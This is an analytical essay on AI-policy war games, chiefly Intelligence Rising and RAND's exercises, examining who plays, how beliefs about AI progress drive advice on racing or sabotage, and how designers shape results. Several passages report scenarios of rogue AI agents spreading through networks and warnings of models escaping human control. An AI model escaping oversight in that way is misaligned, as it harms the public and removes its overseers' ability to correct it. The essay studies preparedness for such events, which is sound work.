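Playing the United States was difficult too, even for Americans. Every two turns, which represent four years, a dice roll adjusted for circumstances decides a US presidential election. If the other party wins, the players have to play a new president from that party. The facilitators found that US citizens were not good at switching quickly between playing a Democrat and a Republican, and that a change from a Democrat to a Republican usually disrupted trust and existing agreements. How much it did so depended on how the players portrayed the new president.

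Gruetzemacher and colleagues read that variation as a sign of real uncertainty about what such a president would do. It could also come from players who don't know the other party well and fall back on a caricature, and the game offers no way to tell which.

This weakens the comparison with China. The US team faced elections, and the facilitators describe no equivalent for the Chinese team, so some of the American unpredictability came from the rules. The Chinese team had no voters to satisfy and was often played by people who cared about AI safety, who could use the role to do what they thought any sensible government should do. On this reading, "China" acted responsibly because its players were the least constrained. The real Chinese government may be cautious about AI, but these games provide very little evidence that it is.

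There is also no count of how often the pattern appeared. The finding comes from the recollections of three facilitators who had helped design the game and had regularly exchanged experiences. They had filled in a documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games. A colleague who had not run any games led them through a structured process: each facilitator listed insights separately, then the three grouped them together. This helps prevent one person from dominating the result, but it does not correct for an assumption that all three share.

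The players' portrayal of China may already have influenced opinions about the real country. The facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, say they have grown more accepting of China "winning" an AI race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They hold that losing a race while keeping one's autonomy is far better than a global catastrophe, a view that does not depend on the players. But they also cite the care that players took over safety when acting as China, and the strength of that reason depends on how accurately the players portrayed the country.

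The designers of SIGNAL, an online and board game about nuclear weapons, ran into the same problem and removed real countries altogether. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) reports that in early tests, even a superficial resemblance to a real state changed how people played. The designers drew a map unlike any real one and avoided making any country red, in case players took it for an adversary. Lakkaraju and Reddie explain that abstract countries reduce the effect of cultural stereotypes and role-playing.

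*Intelligence Rising*'s designers could borrow the idea to test their own result, by running some games with the usual country names and others with the same rules but invented names. If the state with China's rules acted just as responsibly under the name "Purple", the rules would be the likely cause. If it acted less responsibly, the likely cause would be the players' image of China. Further games with former Chinese officials on the Chinese team would show how far the outsiders' image of China differs from that of people who have worked in its government.

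RAND's standard exercise has no Chinese team, so no one has to play Chinese officials, but it still depends on guesses about how Beijing would act. In all four runs of *Robot Insurgency*, players wanted to set up a back channel with China before any such crisis, but there was no separate China team that could have refused.

### Whether expertise changes the moves

Researchers have disputed the assumption, made so far in this argument, that real decision-makers would play differently from students and analysts. *Next-generation wargames* (Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, *Science*, 2018) argued for running war games as scientific experiments. Such games need hundreds of runs to detect a small effect, and too few senior officials have the time to play in them. Researchers therefore have to recruit more widely or, as some now do, use language models as players.

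The following year *Science* printed a critical letter, *Applying wargames to real-world policies* (Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues, 2019), together with the team's response. The critics questioned whether players from outside the policy elite are suitable for research on national and international security. "Elite" in this debate generally means current or former senior policymakers. They know things a student does not, such as what allies will tolerate and which orders a bureaucracy will carry out. Letchford and colleagues, of the team behind SIGNAL, accept that anyone who collects data from the general public has to find out whether expertise changes behaviour.

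SIGNAL allowed a partial test. Three players lead the invented countries of Green, Purple and Orange for five rounds, scoring points for infrastructure, resources and the defence of their territory. Only Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) analysed 425 games with 1,275 players to find out whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, which have a limited effect such as a small blast, make nuclear use more likely. Players were randomly assigned to one of two versions. In 209 games Green and Purple had only ordinary high-yield weapons, and in 216 they also had tailored ones.

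The odds that somebody would use a nuclear weapon were only 2% higher with tailored weapons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reported standard error is compatible with anything from a one-third fall in the odds to a rise of more than half.

Before playing, players answered questions about their education, their knowledge of nuclear issues and whether they had worked in national security. Reddie and Goldblum compared games that had more players with these backgrounds to games that had fewer, and found "only negligible differences" in nuclear use. This is the best evidence in the dispute that games with non-elite players can be informative, but it has several weaknesses.

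The estimates are imprecise. On the published figures, the odds of nuclear use in games where all three players had worked in national security could be anywhere from about half to about three times the odds in games where none had. Although no difference was found, this range is far too wide to show that there is none.

Hardly anyone in the sample can have been an elite player in the critics' sense. The players came from a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit), a Berkeley laboratory that runs social science experiments, and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small tasks. Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju (2021) report in *Experiences with SIGNAL* that most of the recorded sessions used paid participants, but about a third of the players were unpaid members of the public. Having worked in national security is also very different from having advised a president.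 Letchford and colleagues say that SIGNAL does not offer the contact with professional policymakers that a discussion-based war game can.

Some players also provoked others with deliberately irrational moves or used nuclear weapons at random. If experts and non-experts both sometimes do this, any difference between them is harder to see.

Some results did vary with expertise. Each additional player with a national security background raised the odds that somebody would use a high-yield weapon by about 40%, which was statistically significant. Players who said they knew about nuclear issues seemed less likely to be the first to use a nuclear weapon. Their odds were about a quarter lower, but the evidence for this was weaker. Reddie and Goldblum tested several traits in several ways, so one or two such findings could be flukes. If they are real, working in national security and knowing about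 nuclear issues affect play in opposite ways, and "expertise" is too broad a category to use when recruiting players.

The similarity between experienced and inexperienced players is also weak evidence of how governments would act, because both groups may differ from governments. The regression implies that players used a nuclear weapon in about 73% of the games without tailored weapons, whereas no government has used one in war since 1945.

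A larger body of evidence comes from ordinary experiments. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected studies that had run the same experiment on political elites and the public, and compared the effects on the two groups. The effects differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons (11.7%) after a correction for the number of tests, according to the summary of his 2022 analysis in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022). The finding survived many of Guntermann and Lenz's further checks, though they add a qualification.

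Kertzer's comparison is about the effect of a change. It gives some reason to expect that a factor that shifts students' decisions would shift officials' decisions by a similar amount, but not that the two groups would be equally likely to make a given decision without it. As with SIGNAL, a comparison that finds no significant difference may have included too few politicians to detect one.

Kertzer also looked at levels of opinion, and found that elites and the public hold similar views on foreign policy after allowing for their demographic characteristics. In the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), he attributes many of the gaps in attitudes to "basic compositional differences" rather than expertise. If cabinet members and junior analysts disagree, it may be because they differ in things like age, sex or education.

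In SIGNAL, women's odds of being the first to use a nuclear weapon were 28% lower than men's. Reddie and Goldblum found stronger statistical evidence for this difference than for one based on knowledge of nuclear issues. The Hoover Institution accordingly advises designers of analytic games to match real decision-makers in demographics as well as expertise. Smith and colleagues publish job categories for their 50 players but not age, sex or party, so readers can't adjust the results for those traits.

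Research on domestic politics suggests that the pressures of office also matter. Curtis Bram ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found that all were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. But the tendency was especially strong among politicians in highly competitive districts. A former deputy secretary who plays in a war game has years of experience, but no longer risks losing a post to a rival.

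None of these studies involved a cabinet in an AGI crisis, but they are evidence against dismissing a game just because students played it or trusting one just because former officials did. Reddie (2024), in slides for a talk on war-gaming, still says designers face hard choices, including who gets to play and how to know whether the results are representative.

### What a varied group is good for

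RAND did not want all its players to resemble a Principals Committee, which is a good answer to the complaint that they don't. People with different experience notice different problems, and Smith and colleagues particularly wanted a broad range of players because AGI is so uncertain and might affect so many things. They kept the exercise short partly so that they could run it with many different audiences.

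In one *Robot Insurgency* run, players pointed out that a rogue AI of this kind would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government would need another secure way to communicate before it could coordinate a response. Every group had recommended measures that required large-scale coordination, but Smith and colleagues attribute the point about telecommunications to a single exercise.

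A calculation with invented numbers shows why variety helps. Suppose one AI analyst in a hundred would think of a particular idea. If 50 analysts play, and each thinks independently, the chance that at least one has the idea is about 39%. If ten of them are replaced with telecommunications engineers, one in five of whom would think of it, the chance rises to 93%. When the aim is to find an idea, only one player needs to have it, so the group doesn't need to resemble a cabinet.

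This fully answers the objection for one of the five claims people draw from games, the claim that a move such as sabotage is conceivable. A junior analyst can show that a move is conceivable as well as a former deputy secretary can, provided that people who know the government agree it could make the move.

Variety among players also helps when a game is used to argue that officials lack something they would need. Outsiders may notice a gap that officials have stopped seeing, though someone still has to check that the gap is real.

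Researchers need an experiment to show that a particular factor changes decisions, even if their players are a varied group. Kertzer's analysis gives them some grounds for running that experiment with players who are not officials.

The reply doesn't support the other two claims: that most groups would choose sabotage, and that the US government probably would. Variety among the groups makes a count of their choices harder to interpret. If two of the four *Robot Insurgency* groups had recommended sabotage, it would matter a lot whether they were the eleven officials of run 4 and the analysts of run 3, or two of the mixed groups. No president has a committee that is two-thirds analysts, which is what an average over all four groups would describe.

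## What players believe about the speed of AI progress

Two officials who want the same things for their country can hear the same briefing about a Chinese AI programme and give opposite advice because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. One expects AI to go from human level to overwhelming superiority within months, so he sees a rival's head start as an emergency. The other expects years of steady improvement and thinks the response can wait for next year's budget. Their job titles do not reveal which view each holds.

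### Beliefs and advice in *Two Moonshots*

RAND's *Two Moonshots* scenario makes this disagreement explicit. It involves a $200 billion Chinese plan to reach AGI within twelve months. In Girven's summary, China announces the plan, but in Predd and colleagues' account, players read US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on it. Players might doubt the first version because an announcement could be a boast, and the second because the intelligence could be mistaken. In both, twelve months is China's target, and players have to judge whether anyone could meet it. They have to make a similar judgment in turn 2, when an American company claims to have reached AGI because its system has passed a performance threshold.

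Across the six runs, players' advice depended on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who thought it would recommended a more aggressive response, which the US government could carry out only by cutting short its usual procedures. They also gave more serious thought to options that might help American AI development but make the military relationship with China less stable.

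Players' advice also depended on how much time they thought was left, which depended on what they meant by AGI. A player with a modest definition can accept the company's claim and still expect to have years to adapt, while a player who means a system that soon becomes superhuman may expect only weeks.

Players also disagreed about whether to worry more about China or about AI itself. Those most concerned about falling behind wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's, while those more concerned about the risks to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

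Even the less dramatic proposals involved assumptions about speed. Players often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. A government can hand over data in days, but power stations take years to build, so relaxing energy regulations mostly helps in a long race. A player who believes the company's claim and expects a fast takeoff has little reason to prioritize relaxing them.

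Predd and colleagues do not say how many players held each belief or how the six groups divided. Nobody assigned the beliefs, so players' policy preferences could have shaped what they believed about AI. A player who already wants to confront China may find a fast takeoff easier to believe because it justifies confrontation. The six runs are therefore good evidence of how players argued, but weaker evidence that their beliefs about AI caused their recommendations.

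### A threshold for sabotage

A simple calculation shows how much a belief can matter. CNAS (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene against China's AI development. Suppose the players in such an exercise are considering sabotage of a rival's data centres. Let *p* be the chance that the rival would otherwise gain a decisive lead, *q* the chance that sabotage would prevent it, *L* the loss avoided and *C* the cost of the operation, including likely retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile, on average, if

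*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

Suppose everyone agrees that *q* = 0.5, *L* = 100 and *C* = 10, with *L* and *C* in arbitrary units of harm to their country. The condition becomes 50*p* > 10, or *p* > 0.2. A group that puts the chance of a decisive lead at 5% expects sabotage to prevent 2.5 units of harm but cause 10, so it rejects sabotage. A group with the same values that puts the chance at 40% expects sabotage to prevent 20 units, so it goes ahead.

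Players can fall on opposite sides of the threshold without disagreeing much about the underlying questions. For the rival to gain a decisive lead, its programme has to reach AGI, AGI has to bring a fast takeoff, and the takeoff has to leave others unable to catch up. A player who gives each step a 50% chance, given the steps before it, puts the chance of all three at 12.5%. A player who gives each step 70% puts it at about 34%. The first estimate is below the threshold and the second is above it, although the players differ by only 20 percentage points at each step.

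Group decisions can magnify the effect of recruitment. Suppose committees of 13 decide by majority vote, and each member holds either the 5% estimate or the 40% estimate, with only those who hold the higher one voting for sabotage. If organisers draw members at random from a pool in which 30% hold the higher estimate, about 6% of committees will choose sabotage. Raising that share to 60% increases the proportion to about 77%. Members of real committees persuade one another and seldom simply count votes, but changing who is invited could still make a rare move look normal. Organisers who recruit mainly people already interested in AI may have made such a change unintentionally.

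The calculation leaves out a good deal. A state might fear that sabotage would start a war it could not limit, and then no single figure for *C* would be adequate. Officials may also refuse on legal or moral grounds, whatever the expected benefit. They would still need to estimate *p* to know what benefit they were giving up.

In quite a few games of *Intelligence Rising*, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from reaching radically transformative AI. In one of their examples, the Chinese government and Tencent jointly launch a cyber operation against Alphabet's research. Yet the facilitators also found that more than one team often reached this level of AI on the final turn, so players sometimes used force to prevent a monopoly that often did not occur. The attacks may have helped to prevent it in some games, and the victory conditions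 gave teams other reasons to attack. The attacks are still evidence that players feared a decisive lead, but they are not evidence that a real AI race would produce one.

### When the fear is of AI as well as of the rival

Besides options such as sabotage, a government has to decide how fast to run its own programme. RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) describes a study which found that the United States and China could face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither competed. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also uses game theory, modelling the race as a series of interactions between the two countries.

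A one-round game with invented numbers shows where players' beliefs matter. Each state either races or holds back. If only one races, it has a probability *p* of gaining a decisive lead, in which case it gains 100 and its rival loses 100. If both race, their chances of a lead cancel out. Each state that races also adds two percentage points to the risk of an AI catastrophe, in which both states would each lose 1,000.

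Racing improves a state's expected result by 100*p*, because it either gives the state the chance of a lead or takes that chance away from the rival. The added risk lowers its expected result by 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. Racing is therefore better whenever *p* is above 0.2, whatever the other side does. If both governments believe *p* is 0.4, both will race and each can expect to lose 40, though they would have lost nothing if both had held back. If both believe *p* is 0.05, neither has a reason to race.

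Beliefs about danger matter just as much. If each racing state adds five percentage points of risk, the expected loss from racing rises to 50 and the threshold to 0.5, so even a government that believes *p* is 0.4 will hold back. This fits the split among players in *Two Moonshots*, where those who stressed the risks of AI preferred an understanding with China. An observer who recorded only the players' recommendations could mistake a disagreement about technical risk for a difference in attitude to China.

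### A lead that the designers stipulate

Designers can also decide the question for the players. In *Cyber Surprise*, a scenario dated March 2026, they stipulated a Chinese lead in AI, and players reportedly favoured an aggressive response. Girven named it as one of the scenarios RAND would report on after *Two Moonshots*.

The contrast with *Two Moonshots* is what we would expect from the threshold. If a briefing convinces everyone that a rival's lead is real and will be decisive, *p* is 1, and sabotage in the earlier example avoids an expected loss of 50 but causes a loss of 10. The groups that started at 5% and 40% now agree. Their agreement would be useful evidence about what people do once they accept the premise, but it would not show how many would have accepted it from a real intelligence report. The two RAND scenarios also differ in ways other than the stipulated lead, so comparing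 them cannot isolate its effect.

A real president is unlikely to get such a clear premise. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* cautions that it is difficult to estimate how quickly China will match the most capable American models in cyber operations, but says most assessments suggest that China either has such capabilities already or will have them in slightly less than a year. A scenario about advanced Chinese cyber capabilities is therefore reasonable. But those assessments are about China matching the United States, not leading it, and even a lead in cyber operations might not be decisive. Officials who accepted that estimate could still disagree about whether there was an emergency.

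### The pace that designers build in

Every scenario about future AI has to assume some rate of progress, and players who would have chosen a different rate must play with it anyway. The AI Futures Project, whose game takes its pace from *AI 2027*, makes its assumption unusually clear. Its later scenario, *AI 2040*, assumes that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted decisively. The group calls the plan in *AI 2040* a recommendation, not a prediction, but the 2030 date is still a claim about the speed of AI progress.

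The AI Futures Project also drew on games when writing both scenarios, so its games and scenarios influence each other. Suppose players in a fast-moving game conclude that governments will have no time to negotiate, and a forecaster then writes that into a scenario. A reader who sees both may count them as two pieces of evidence, although the scenario partly repeats the players' conclusion. The games can still help forecasters notice moves they had overlooked, but they cannot independently confirm the speed of AI progress that their designers assumed.

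In *Intelligence Rising*, the designers deliberately had companies race ahead and create problems for states unless governments regulate or look ahead. The facilitators observed that companies outpaced governments in most games. Policies were usually reactive, and AI became the decisive issue in a US presidential election in only a few games, near the end. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw a lesson from this about how slowly states adapt. Players did fail to act early, but the rules set the penalty for it. A designer who expected slower progress could have given the same players time to catch up.

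The facilitators write that even they often struggle to take in what it would mean for AI progress to continue at the rate of recent years or faster, as it does in their game. They also found that players held a wide range of views about how advanced AI might arrive. A team told that a breakthrough has just happened may therefore follow the rules while privately finding the story far-fetched, which may make its moves bolder or more careless.

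RAND instead asks players to assume that the world 12 to 18 months ahead is much like today's, apart from the changes in the scenario. According to Smith and colleagues, players are also to assume that vulnerabilities stay comparable to today's.

Current measurements make that assumption look doubtful. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI "time horizons" are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It was about an hour in March 2025, shortly before RAND began its *Robot Insurgency* runs. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

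If *d* is the doubling time in months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months. With *d* = 3.6, it grows about tenfold in 12 months and 32-fold in 18. A 27-hour horizon would therefore reach roughly 270 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work, after 12 months and 860 hours, or five months of work, after 18. The trend may not last. METR's tasks are also largely about software, so a tenfold increase doesn't make a model ten times better at everything. But an official planning for a crisis 18 months away should not assume that the government's tools, or its enemies', will stay as they are.

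RAND sensibly kept most of the world as it is today, because players can draw on what they know about current agencies and alliances, and a two-hour exercise leaves no time to explain a new economy. As a result, a present-day government faces a future AI. Players in *Robot Insurgency* thought that the United States could not analyse a hostile AI system quickly enough. But by the time such a system existed, American agencies might have much better AI tools for the job. They might also depend on AI so heavily that shutting down infected systems would do more damage. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, so the assumption could make the government look more or less helpless than it would be.

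Shamir and colleagues explain that RAND's European branch drew on the 2026 International AI Safety Report for its exercises with German, Dutch and French officials. A published assessment gives players a shared starting point and lets readers check where the designers' picture of AI came from and whether it is out of date. Designers still have to choose a pace of AI progress for the exercise.

### How play changes beliefs

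Playing a game may change what players expect from AI. *Intelligence Rising* is partly meant to do this, since one of its two stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks from AI. If players become more worried during the game, an analyst who surveys them only afterwards will overstate how worried such people normally are.

The facilitators report that running the games has made them significantly more concerned about an AI race, especially that it could lead to direct military conflict. They also report swinging between optimism and pessimism about whether the outcome will be good for humanity.

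These observations are useful, but it is hard to know how much of the change came from playing. ChatGPT came out during the series of games, and people who had never played a war game also changed their minds about AI in those years. The facilitators noticed that later players knew more about AI risk than earlier ones. Pooling all 43 games therefore combines groups that probably began with different expectations about how fast AI would advance.

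A scenario can also affect people who never played it. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) criticises the coverage of AI companies' planning for a major cyberattack. Lawson reports that the companies expect one within 6 to 12 months. He sees the coverage as repeating a pattern from thirty years of cybersecurity debate, in which journalists treat a scenario as evidence of the threat it describes and serious people's worry as a further reason to worry.

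He is right that rehearsing an attack does not make it more likely to happen. But the executives' forecast could contain real information, because people inside AI companies have seen models that the public has not. They also have an interest in shaping the laws that might follow an attack. A reader should want to know what they have seen, and give no weight to the fact that the exercise took place.

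War games are harder to use as forecasts when they change players' beliefs. Suppose a deputy secretary enters a game thinking there is a 5% chance of a decisive lead, leaves thinking the chance is 25%, and later advises a real president. On the earlier numbers, this change takes the official past the threshold for sabotage. If the official then recommends sabotage, the game will seem to have predicted advice that it partly caused. Exercises designed to prepare governments could have this effect because they succeed in changing what officials believe.

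### What real decision-makers seem to believe

To apply a game's results to a government, a forecaster needs some idea of what people in that government expect from AI. Surveys show that expectations can differ widely. In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they disagreed mostly about the future.

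Neither AI company staff nor the general public closely resembles a cabinet. AI company staff have direct experience of the technology, but many may have chosen to work on it because they expected fast progress. The public is more like the voters a president answers to than the president's advisers. An exercise with many players from AI companies could still start from a very different forecast than one with players from other backgrounds.

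The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). These dates are compatible with the Anthropic percentages because the milestone, which is close to some definitions of AGI, is much more demanding than a single great discovery.

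Even so, the panel's dates are much later than the AI Futures Project's 2030 date for superintelligence. A government that accepted 2050 would probably doubt that a Chinese programme could reach AGI in twelve months, while one that accepted 2030 might find the programme alarming. The panel answered in April and May 2026. At METR's doubling rate, AI time horizons would have more than tripled between May and November, so the same people might give earlier dates today.

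The public has mostly speeches and official writing to judge what heads of government think, since surveys of this kind do not reveal it. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In the statement, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI could be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. That is close to what people in the field call the start of a takeoff.

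An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, went further in some respects. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned of signs that frontier models are already escaping human constraints, and of an intelligence explosion that could threaten human survival. The essay treats a fast takeoff as a real possibility, but one essay in a party journal does not establish what China's top leaders expect, or when they expect it.

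Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, by contrast, describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress because of constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy priorities. A government that believed the first to AGI would gain a decisive lead might put nearly everything into getting there first, but it might also spread its efforts if it lacked the computing power to win. A government's funding is usually better evidence of its beliefs than its publications, but in this case the funding fits more than one belief.

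President Trump announced an agency called AI Force in mid-September 2026. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) presents this as a response to industry leaders who had spoken of a need to slow AI development, and notes that opponents of a voluntary slowdown fear its effect on competition with China. Someone could oppose a slowdown because they think a decisive lead is likely, because ordinary commercial and military competition matters enough without one, or because slowing down is unpopular. Only the first reason would put *p* above the threshold for sabotage.

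All these statements were made to an audience, which may have shaped them. Burnham wants other countries to join a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and a sense of urgency helps him win support. The statement in a Chinese journal may be meant to prepare officials for new rules or to signal to foreigners that Beijing takes the danger seriously. Leaders may also understate their fears to avoid causing panic or revealing a secret programme.

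Some of what shapes players' beliefs never becomes public. The Washington Times (2025) reported that lawmakers met privately with US Cyber Command and two other defence bodies before a March 2025 Senate hearing, where a RAND witness warned that AGI could act against its designers' intentions. Outsiders can read the testimony but cannot know whether the hearing or the private meeting changed anyone's mind.

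The British and Chinese warnings also concern loss of control more than a rival's decisive lead. In the model of the race, fearing the first is a reason to hold back and fearing the second is a reason to speed up. A leader who talks about an intelligence explosion might believe in both dangers. Until we know how that leader weighs them, we can't tell from the speech whether the leader would propose a treaty or order sabotage.

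### Recording beliefs before play

Game organisers could easily remove some of this uncertainty by asking players to answer a few questions in writing, before the briefing and before anyone else has spoken. By what year do you expect AI that can do nearly all intellectual work? How long after that do you expect AI to far surpass people? How likely is it that the first country to build such AI would gain a lead that others could not overcome? How likely is a catastrophe that no government intended? Organisers would need to define the terms in each question, because otherwise a player's answer about AGI will partly depend on what the player thinks the word means.

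Analysts could first use the answers to check whether players' advice followed from their beliefs. Girven says that RAND's exercises reveal where experts converge and where their intuitions diverge. With those beliefs on record, analysts could tell whether two players who disagreed about sabotage also disagreed about the chance of a decisive lead, or whether they agreed about AI but differed over how much risk of war to accept. A technical briefing might resolve the first kind of disagreement but would do little to resolve the second.

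Recording players' beliefs would also help forecasters apply the results to other groups. Suppose 80% of players who think a decisive lead likely recommend sabotage, and 20% of those who think it unlikely do. If 70% of the players think it likely, then 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62% of them will recommend sabotage. If a forecaster has reason to think that only 25% of senior officials share that belief, the estimate for officials is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%. This adjustment assumes that officials and players with the same belief would act alike, which may be wrong. The forecaster also needs an estimate of what officials believe, and speeches are a poor source for one. But without the players' answers, the forecaster cannot adjust the 62% at all.

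Repeating the questions after each turn would show how much the scenario itself changed players' minds. This would help interpret the warning about job losses that Sytsma and colleagues report from RAND's economic games. If most of those players had already expected rapid displacement, the warning would be a fairly direct report of opinion in the circles they came from. Otherwise, it would show how persuasive two hours with the scenario can be.

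The questions could influence play by making people think about a decisive lead before it comes up in the game. Organisers can test for this by giving the questionnaire to a random selection of groups and comparing their moves with those of the other groups.

To test whether players' beliefs cause their moves, designers would have to vary the beliefs. They could randomly assign groups an intelligence estimate that puts the chance of a decisive Chinese lead at either 5% or 40%, and keep the rest of the scenario identical. Some players would not believe the estimate, so the designers should ask afterwards what figure they had in mind when they decided. If both sets of groups gave much the same advice, the threshold calculation would be a poor description of how such committees decide, and organisers could worry less about how many players who expect a fast takeoff they invite.

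## How the scenario, the options and the facilitator shape the moves

Players bring their own beliefs about AI to a game, but they apply them to a situation that somebody else has written. *Wargame Pathologies* (2019), a study by the research organisation CNA of how war games fail, divides a game into ten elements, including its objectives, scenario, rules, analysis and audience. The players, the controllers who run the game and the observers who watch it together make up only one element. Designers, facilitators and analysts determine most of the others, and any of them can bias the result without meaning to.

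### From briefing to findings in *Robot Insurgency*

Smith and colleagues' most prominent finding from *Robot Insurgency* is that the United States needs a fast way to identify who is behind an attack. All four groups discussed the attacker's identity, which is unsurprising because the designers withheld it in turn 1 and then invited players to consider who was responsible. The players themselves worked out that it mattered because the responses to different attackers were incompatible. That reasoning is useful even though the designers prompted it, and it is much more informative than the agreement among the groups.

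The facilitator presents a list of courses of action as the work of the players' staffs, but Smith and colleagues do not reproduce it, so a reader can't tell which recommendations the players thought of and which they picked from the list. In their summary of turn 1, the US government considers a shutdown of digital systems to contain AI agents, and military options against states that seem to be involved. Shutdowns feature heavily in the results. Players in every run questioned whether the country could carry out a large one, and they asked for ways to switch off only the riskiest systems. If a shutdown was on the list, the designers raised the subject and the players found the practical problems with it.

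A list can also influence a choice without containing a bad option. People often favour something in the middle, and a limited cyberattack looks moderate on a list that runs from a diplomatic protest to an air strike. The same cyberattack may look reckless if it is the most aggressive option on a milder list. RAND's format resembles real decisions in that presidents also choose from options their staffs have prepared. But real departments compete to get their own proposals in front of the president, and a dissatisfied cabinet secretary can tell the staff to write new ones.

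In turn 2 the crisis develops, "usually for the worse", whatever the players recommended. A group that wanted to isolate infected networks at once faces the same spreading AI agents as a group that preferred to wait, so neither learns whether its advice would have worked. Many players concluded that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. Smith and colleagues attribute this to how far the agents had spread in the scenario, which was the designers' choice. A milder turn 2 might have left the same players fairly confident in the tools they had.

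The designers also decided that the agents would not communicate and would have no known motives. All four groups then looked for ways to attack them, with ideas ranging from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. The players had nobody to negotiate with, so their search for ways to attack is not evidence that they preferred force to negotiation. Players wanted to understand the AI's motives so that they could communicate with it.

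The designers also made small edits to the scenario between runs, based on what they had learned from earlier ones, so later groups probably received a more polished version. If Smith and colleagues numbered the runs in order, run 4, the only one played entirely by current and former officials, also used the most heavily edited scenario. A difference between that group and the others could come from the players' backgrounds or from the edits.

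Finally, to turn two hours of discussion into findings, RAND analysts who had watched the exercises later reviewed the notetakers' records and decided which judgments had mattered most. The result is a list of seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks. This format suits a report about preparedness, but it doesn't easily accommodate the conclusion that the government already has most of what it needs.

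Some of the findings are the analysts' inferences. In two runs, for instance, players discussed how the public might react, and Smith and colleagues conclude that the government needs a way to track how the public perceives the threat. That is sensible, but another analyst might have concluded from the same discussions that the government needs a better spokesperson.

RAND could measure how much the coding depends on the analyst by having two people code the same notes separately. The raw agreement rate would overstate their consistency, because they would sometimes agree by chance. To correct for this, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, (*a* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *a* is the observed rate of agreement and *e* is the rate expected by chance. If each analyst marks half of the issues as critical and they agree on 70% of them, *e* is 0.5 and kappa is only 0.4.

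Smith and colleagues plan to vary the scenario more deliberately. In future runs, players may be able to attribute the attack quickly, or critical infrastructure may be better protected. If RAND assigned groups to these versions at random, it could begin to measure how much the missing information mattered.

### Rules and outcomes in *Intelligence Rising*

The designers' influence is easier to trace in *Intelligence Rising*, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues list many of the game's recurring storylines next to the rules involved. For five of these storylines, the table below separates the rule or ruling from the choice it left to players.

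| What often happened | Rule or ruling behind it | What players still chose |
|---|---|---|
| The side that was behind attacked the leader | Teams have set victory conditions, and military and cyber power to use | Whether to attack, negotiate or accept defeat |
| Somebody broke an AI treaty | In an optional "defection check", the facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will comply | Whether to comply |
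| US policy changed abruptly | Dice decide a presidential election every two turns | How the new president behaved |
| China nationalised AI companies more easily | US attempts have to pass extra checks | Whether to try |
| Several teams reached radically transformative AI together | The facilitator can announce a breakthrough that all teams may use | Whether to build and deploy it |

A team that is losing on the last turn can attack the leader without having to save military power for later, rebuild afterwards or face voters who have lost relatives. The victory conditions also reward it for stopping its rival, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum. Still, no rule required an attack. The games are decent evidence that people who see a rival about to win everything may consider force, but poor evidence of how often a government would use it.

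Players also chose whether to break treaties, though the rules made cheating easier. Few games produced an agreement to slow AI or develop it jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each party privately whether it would honour the deal, and said how hard cheating would be, given the effort put into verification. At least one party usually cheated. A team could do so just by telling the facilitator, whereas a real government would have to hide a research programme for months or years and trust hundreds of people to keep quiet.

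The finding of "usually at least one defection" also sounds worse than it is, because one party can break an agreement while most keep their word. If each of *k* parties cheats with probability *d*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *d*)^*k*. With four parties and a 25% chance for each, that is 68%.

Elections disrupted play through both the rules and the players' choices. The dice produced the change of president, but US teams were often preoccupied with the vote beforehand and sometimes used their scarce actions solely to improve their party's chances. Players chose to do this, and real presidents make similar choices. The designers' timetable still determined how often elections disrupted play.

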